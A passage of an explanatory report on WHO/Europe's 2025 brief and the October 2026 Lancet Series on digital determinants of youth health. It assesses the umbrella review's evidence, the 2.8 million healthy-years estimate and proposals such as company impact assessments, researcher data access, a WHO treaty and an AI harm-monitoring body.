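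| Strengthen the health workforce | Regular training on social media, more counselling and addiction support | Health services |
| Increase research | Long-term studies, experiments, standard measures | Governments and other research funders |
| Invest in alternatives to screens | Playgrounds, youth clubs, screen-free zones | National and local government, with schools, businesses and families |

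Some of this advice is in tension with the research behind it. The brief proposes teaching digital literacy several times and lists it as a factor that protects young people. The journal version of the review also lists it as a risk factor, because more skilled users may spend longer online and meet more dangers. The brief also proposes higher, enforceable age limits for certain platforms and devices, while Holly, Vishwanath and colleagues warn that blanket bans could cut young people off from real benefits. Narrow limits would be compatible with this warning, but the brief does not specify an age or name the platforms.

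The precautionary principle underlies all eight priorities. WHO/Europe wants technology companies to have to show that their products are safe for young people, instead of leaving others to prove harm. Supporters can point to bisphenol A, a chemical that several countries banned from children's products before the evidence was conclusive. But it is hard to decide what would count as proof of safety for a product that helps one teenager and harms another. Companies would face the same measurement problems as researchers, and governments would need to set a standard of evidence before they could enforce the rule. Companies do, however, hold detailed data on how people use their products. Requiring them to share it might be the most useful proposal, because it would help whichever side bears the burden of proof.

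The partners publicised WHO/Europe's brief, *Addressing the digital determinants of youth mental health and well-being*. Slides on the Council of Europe's website present it as a plan to make digital environments healthier, delay exposure, build resilience and help those already harmed. The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations, which had contributed to the brief, also promoted it (EFPA's *Digital determinants of youth mental health* (2025)).

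There is much less evidence that governments acted on it. In 2025 the Council of the EU concluded that it would be prudent for countries to take preventive measures even while the risks remained partly unknown. This matches the brief's reasoning, and the underlying review was meant to support the Polish presidency, so some influence is plausible. But there is no public sign that any health ministry has adopted the eight priorities or changed a rule because of them.

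WHO's 2026 commentary *The digital choices shaping our children’s health* also calls digital environments, including generative AI systems, powerful determinants of health. WHO staff had worked on both the brief and the list of 127 determinants, so the lab is only one possible source of the idea.

### Advice on AI in health

The lab has published little on the governance of AI in health. At the launch, Kickbusch said it would explore how "digital/AI transformations" could improve health and strengthen citizenship (ICT&health's *A new global initiative to build trusted digital-first health systems*). None of the main outputs on Fondation Botnar's project page is specifically about AI. The Lancet Series of October 2026 contains a proposal on the subject, but before then the lab's advice was mostly in passages of the 2025 brief.

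The brief's most concrete proposals concern recommender systems, the software that selects what each user sees. Platforms would switch personalisation off by default and give researchers data on how it affects health. In the EU, health ministries would help monitor compliance with the Digital Services Act, which already requires very large platforms to be more open about their algorithms. The brief does not specify which authority would enforce the new default settings.

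WHO/Europe's advice on chatbots is less detailed. It recommends involving young people in designing chatbots and other generative AI, but proposes no safety test or age limit specific to these tools. It also warns that algorithms that direct people to self-help or psychological services do not guarantee quality. A regulated database of approved online mental health platforms could help, but the brief does not specify who would run it.

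The underlying research is of limited help here. Holly, Vishwanath and colleagues searched the literature in November 2024 and excluded digital treatments for mental health conditions. They found that studies had paid too little attention to AI within platforms.

The brief does not cover clinical AI, such as software that helps doctors diagnose patients. The lab's staff came closest to the subject when they contributed to the list by van Kessel and colleagues, which includes the accuracy, bias and explainability of medical AI as matters for policymakers. The list does not set out rules or assign a regulator.

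An OECD checklist on AI in health policy cites the Data Solidarity Glossary, which is part of the lab's work on data.

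## The Lancet Series of October 2026 and its reception

In early October 2026, *The Lancet* published its long-planned Series of three papers on the digital determinants of health. News outlets from Paraguay to South Korea covered the papers. Their proposals, which include an international treaty and a watchdog for AI, are the most far-reaching of any work connected with the lab.

### The lab's part in the Series

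Thirteen researchers wrote the Series. Europa Press' *Una revisión de 121 estudios asocia el uso problemático de medios digitales* (2026) identifies one of them, Louise Holly, as a member of the lab. Others include Barbara Prainsack, Jay Shaw of the University of Toronto and Falk Müller-Riemenschneider of the National University of Singapore. The lab and the journal jointly hosted the launch webinar, *Unsafe by design?*. DTH-Lab advertised it as a meeting of Series authors, young people, public health leaders, policymakers and governance experts on how to prevent harm instead of responding to it.

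The lab therefore supplied at least one author and helped with the launch, and in 2023 the plan was for it to coordinate the work. These contributions do not make the findings the lab's own. A team led by Natarajan Padmapriya at the National University of Singapore did the largest piece of research behind the Series, according to Гоменюк (2026), *Зонтичный обзор указал на связь использования цифровых медиа с нарушением когнитивного развития*. Fondation Botnar, as the lab's main funder, presumably paid for some of Holly's time, but that is a weak basis for crediting the foundation with the results.

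### Framework, evidence and policy

In *시민 전에 소비자부터 되는 디지털 시대⋯기업 설계, 정부 방치*, Ahn Dohyun, a media researcher at Jeju National University, told 정 (2026) that the papers deal in turn with a conceptual framework, the evidence and policy recommendations.

In the framework, the effects of digital technology on health depend on business models, design decisions and governance as well as users' choices. Shaw's examples are infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised feeds, which companies build to hold people's attention and collect data about them. Shaw therefore does not think that a teenager who keeps scrolling simply lacks self-control. The Series gives more weight to how companies make money than the lab's earlier definition did, which brings it closer to the work of researchers who look for economic and political causes.

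Alex Beattie of Victoria University of Wellington, quoted by Almeida (2026) in *Beyond screen time*, said that many of these ideas are not new to media and technology researchers. For Beattie, the significant change is that public health researchers now see platforms as environments that need governing, rather than leaving responsibility to children, parents and schools.

The second paper, on the health of children and young people, argues that a platform's design, its content and the user's stage of development may matter at least as much as hours spent on a screen, according to ICT&health's *Youth digital health needs more than screen-time limits*. The third paper argues that single measures such as age limits are not enough, and recommends action by companies, national governments and international bodies together.

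### What the umbrella review found

Padmapriya's team published its umbrella review in the journal *eClinicalMedicine* to accompany the Series. It covers 121 systematic reviews, 52 of which include a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results from several studies. Together they draw on 2,790 separate primary studies and more than nine million people aged 0 to 24. The links differ by age, as Гоменюк reports:

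| Age | Links with poorer health or development | Links with better health or development |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | More screen time went with weaker language, thinking, social and emotional skills, behavioural problems, shorter sleep and symptoms of autism spectrum disorders | Educational content suited to the child's age, and watching together with parents, went with better language and thinking |
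| 10 to 24 | Digital media use, including problematic use, went with mental health problems, lower quality of life, less physical activity and suicidal thoughts | Active video games and body-positive content went with greater wellbeing and more physical activity |

The Series focuses most on problematic use, meaning patterns that resemble addiction, whatever the number of hours. It links problematic use to common mental health problems, disturbed sleep and less physical activity, and moderate use to greater wellbeing.

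This definition is better than a count of hours, but it makes the link with depression harder to interpret. Questionnaires on problematic use often include questions about going online to escape bad feelings or neglecting other parts of life, and a depressed teenager is likely to answer yes. Part of the link may therefore come from the way researchers measure problematic use, and it is hard to separate that part from the rest in the review.

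The authors rate the certainty of the evidence for both benefits and harms as low and warn that the links do not establish cause and effect. Marco Bardus, a public health researcher at the University of Birmingham, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a series of papers on digital media use* that almost all the underlying studies are observational and that most collected data at a single point in time. Padmapriya's team also judged two thirds of the included studies to be of low or critically low quality.

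A sample of nine million participants reduces the role of chance, but it does not correct any bias the studies share. To check whether the pandemic had distorted the results, the team left out the pre-pandemic data, and the pooled links stayed the same.

The links are also small, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Risiken durch digitale Medien im Kindes- und Jugendalter* (2026). In a separate meta-analysis, *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.09 to 0.21 between social media use and problems such as depression, self-injurious thoughts and substance use, as reported by HealthDay's *digital media tied to risks for child adolescent mental health and development* (2026). A correlation of 0.21 means that social media use can account for about 4% of the variation in the outcome, and a correlation of 0.09 means less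 than 1%.

Such averages can hide larger effects in some groups. In the umbrella review, the link between social media and depression was much stronger for girls than for boys (Hindustan Times' *Largest review yet ties addictive screen habits to poorer mental health* (2026)). However, Bardus noted that harms are easier to measure than benefits and that the research reflects this imbalance. A count of published links may therefore make digital media look worse than they are.

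### The estimate of 2.8 million healthy years

The Series also estimates that spending more than two hours a day on screens might be associated with the loss of about 2.8 million healthy years of life to depression and 240,000 to obesity worldwide each year. Estimates of this type usually count lost healthy years by adding time spent ill, weighted by severity, to years lost to early death.

Researchers normally reach such a figure by estimating what share of an illness would disappear if nobody had the exposure, here more than two hours of screen time, and then multiplying that share by the total healthy years lost to the illness. Wang (2026), in *《柳葉刀》研究：20%青少年抑鬱與螢幕時間相關*, reports that the research links 20% of adolescent depression worldwide to excessive screen use, a figure that appears to be such a share.

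In an invented group of 1,000 teenagers, half spend more than two hours a day on screens. Of the 500 light users, 50 are depressed, as are 70 of the 500 heavy users. If the heavy users had the same risk as the light users, there would be 100 cases of depression instead of 120. The calculation attributes the 20 extra cases, or one in six of the total, to screen time, which assumes that screen time caused them.

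But if those 20 teenagers became depressed first and then withdrew to their phones, a two-hour limit would prevent none of the 20 cases, and the calculation would still give the same result. The result would also be the same if conflict at home had caused both the depression and the screen time. The method gives the number of preventable cases only if screen time causes the whole difference between the two groups, and most of the studies in the umbrella review can't show that it does.

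Müller-Riemenschneider, a co-author, said the projections are meant to illustrate the possible scale of the harm, not measure it precisely. Bardus went a little further and wanted journalists to report the 2.8 million as an illustration rather than an estimate, because the model assumes a causal link that the authors elsewhere say nobody has established. Beattie read the figures similarly and added that much of the research relies on self-reported data and measures digital media use inconsistently.

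The calculation also fits poorly with the rest of the Series. The Series calls for the debate to move beyond screen time, but the 2.8 million figure depends on a two-hour limit, whatever young people do on their screens. The figure gives readers a sense of scale, but a health ministry shouldn't use it to predict a policy's effect.

### Four proposals

The third paper's recommendations include four that would change what companies or international bodies have to do:

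- Companies should assess the possible harms of new products and features before releasing them.
- Governments should require companies to share data on how their features affect health with accredited researchers who work in the public interest.
- Countries should agree a global governance treaty through WHO to set basic rules.
- A specialised international body should monitor the harm that AI does to children and young people.

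The first proposal adopts the 2025 policy brief's idea that companies should have to show that their products are safe. Carolina Scarton, who works on language technology at the University of Sheffield, says this is technically feasible. But Scarton objects, in comments also published by the Science Media Centre, that it relies on companies to assess themselves well and to share meaningful data. Scarton would let vetted researchers see or carry out the whole process, including study design, data, methods and evaluation.

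Suppose a video company wants to introduce autoplay for teenagers and tests it on 10,000 of them for a month. If the company runs the assessment alone, it can choose to measure complaints, find hardly any and declare the feature safe. Researchers who later receive the data may find that nobody recorded late-night use. With the right to audit the assessment, they could have asked for that measure at the start, along with a comparison group and a longer trial.

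The EU's Digital Services Act provides for data access, but the results have been mixed. Scarton said that platforms had rejected legitimate applications without explanation or supplied only limited data. Enforcement is difficult, partly because the companies are headquartered outside Europe. Scarton still considers the law a step in the right direction and said that enforcement had already produced good results. The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors also ask platforms to turn off autoplay, push notifications and similar features by default, and to put safeguards around AI chatbots. Some measures proposed in the Series are therefore already European policy, and other governments could assess how well they work before copying them.

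The proposed treaty has a precedent in the tobacco convention that countries adopted through WHO in 2003. However, a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the United States, where many of the largest platforms are based, left WHO in January 2026. Evidence from poorer countries is also limited. *Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health* (Banerjee and Holly, 2026) reviewed 267 studies that followed young people over time, of which only 40, or 15%, came from low- and middle-income countries. The commission had asked for more such studies in 2021. A treaty based on current evidence would mostly reflect the experience of teenagers in rich countries, and governments elsewhere might reasonably have other priorities, such as getting young people online.

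The AI body is the most specific proposal on AI to come out of work connected with the lab. It has less research behind it than the other three because systematic reviews summarise studies that are often several years old, few of which can cover today's chatbots. This delay is also an argument for the body, which could collect reports of harm from many countries and notice a problem before enough studies existed for a review. Its usefulness would depend on its powers. If it could only monitor, it would need companies to report incidents and national regulators to act on its findings.

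Ahn thought the three papers pointed in the right direction but offered only suggestions. Hwang Soon-chan, a social welfare researcher at Inha University, told 정 that people without ties to the companies should carry out digital impact assessments, a view close to Scarton's.

### Acting before the causes are clear

The Series calls on governments to act now. According to ABC Color's *Lancet* (2026), it argues that immediate measures are justified because so many young people use digital media and there are enough signs of harm. It also argues that gaps in the research should not delay prevention. The commission reasoned in much the same way in 2021. Researchers have published many more studies since then, but they still can't say how much of the harm digital media cause.

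There is a good case for governments not waiting for proof of harm, because small effects add up when almost everyone is exposed to them. If a feature raised the share of depressed teenagers from 10% to 11%, a family doctor would not notice, but there would be a million more cases among 100 million teenage users. This is why Prainsack wants to look at harm across the whole population rather than in isolated cases. Holly adds that the companies hold the most valuable data on how their platforms affect users, so waiting for proof gives them a reason to withhold it.

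The comparison with tobacco is less convincing. Prainsack said that technology companies are copying the tobacco and fossil fuel industries by spreading doubt, discrediting their critics and presenting regulation as a threat to freedom. That may well be true of the companies' tactics. But when cigarette makers cast doubt on the science, researchers had already found that smokers were many times more likely to get lung cancer. The links in the umbrella review are small, and its authors are unsure what causes them, so the companies could be right that the findings are uncertain even if their motives for questioning them are bad.

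How much evidence a government needs should depend on what it plans to do. Giving researchers access to company data would be worthwhile even if the harms were minor, as long as the rules protect users' privacy. Turning off autoplay by default is easy to reverse, and anyone who misses it can switch it back on. The case for keeping everyone under 16 off social media has to be stronger, because the young people who benefit from it would lose those benefits.

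Beattie doubted that such an age limit would work in New Zealand, and preferred safer design, better access to independent data, privacy protection and rules on harmful commercial practices. Cheryl Brown of the University of Canterbury, also quoted by Almeida, warned that exclusion from digital spaces can be as much of a problem as excessive use. The Series does not reject age limits, but the 2025 brief supported them more strongly.

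Some arguments for regulation do not depend on health. Kim Young-wook of Ewha Womans University told 정 that the deeper problem is an industry that captures young people's attention and desires while they are still forming their identities, so that they become consumers before they become citizens. Someone who accepts this can support tighter rules on design even if screen time has no effect on depression. The argument is moral and political, so estimates of lost healthy years cannot settle it.

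New rules could also help to show whether heavy use causes health problems. Studies that follow the same people over time can show whether heavy use came before low mood, but they can't easily rule out a common cause such as trouble at home. Ahn called for independent researchers to test whether each preventive measure reduces harm and what side effects it has. A government could make this easier by introducing a measure in stages. For example, it could have autoplay switched off for teenagers in a randomly chosen half of its regions, and in the other half a year later. Researchers could then compare sleep and mood in the two groups during that year.
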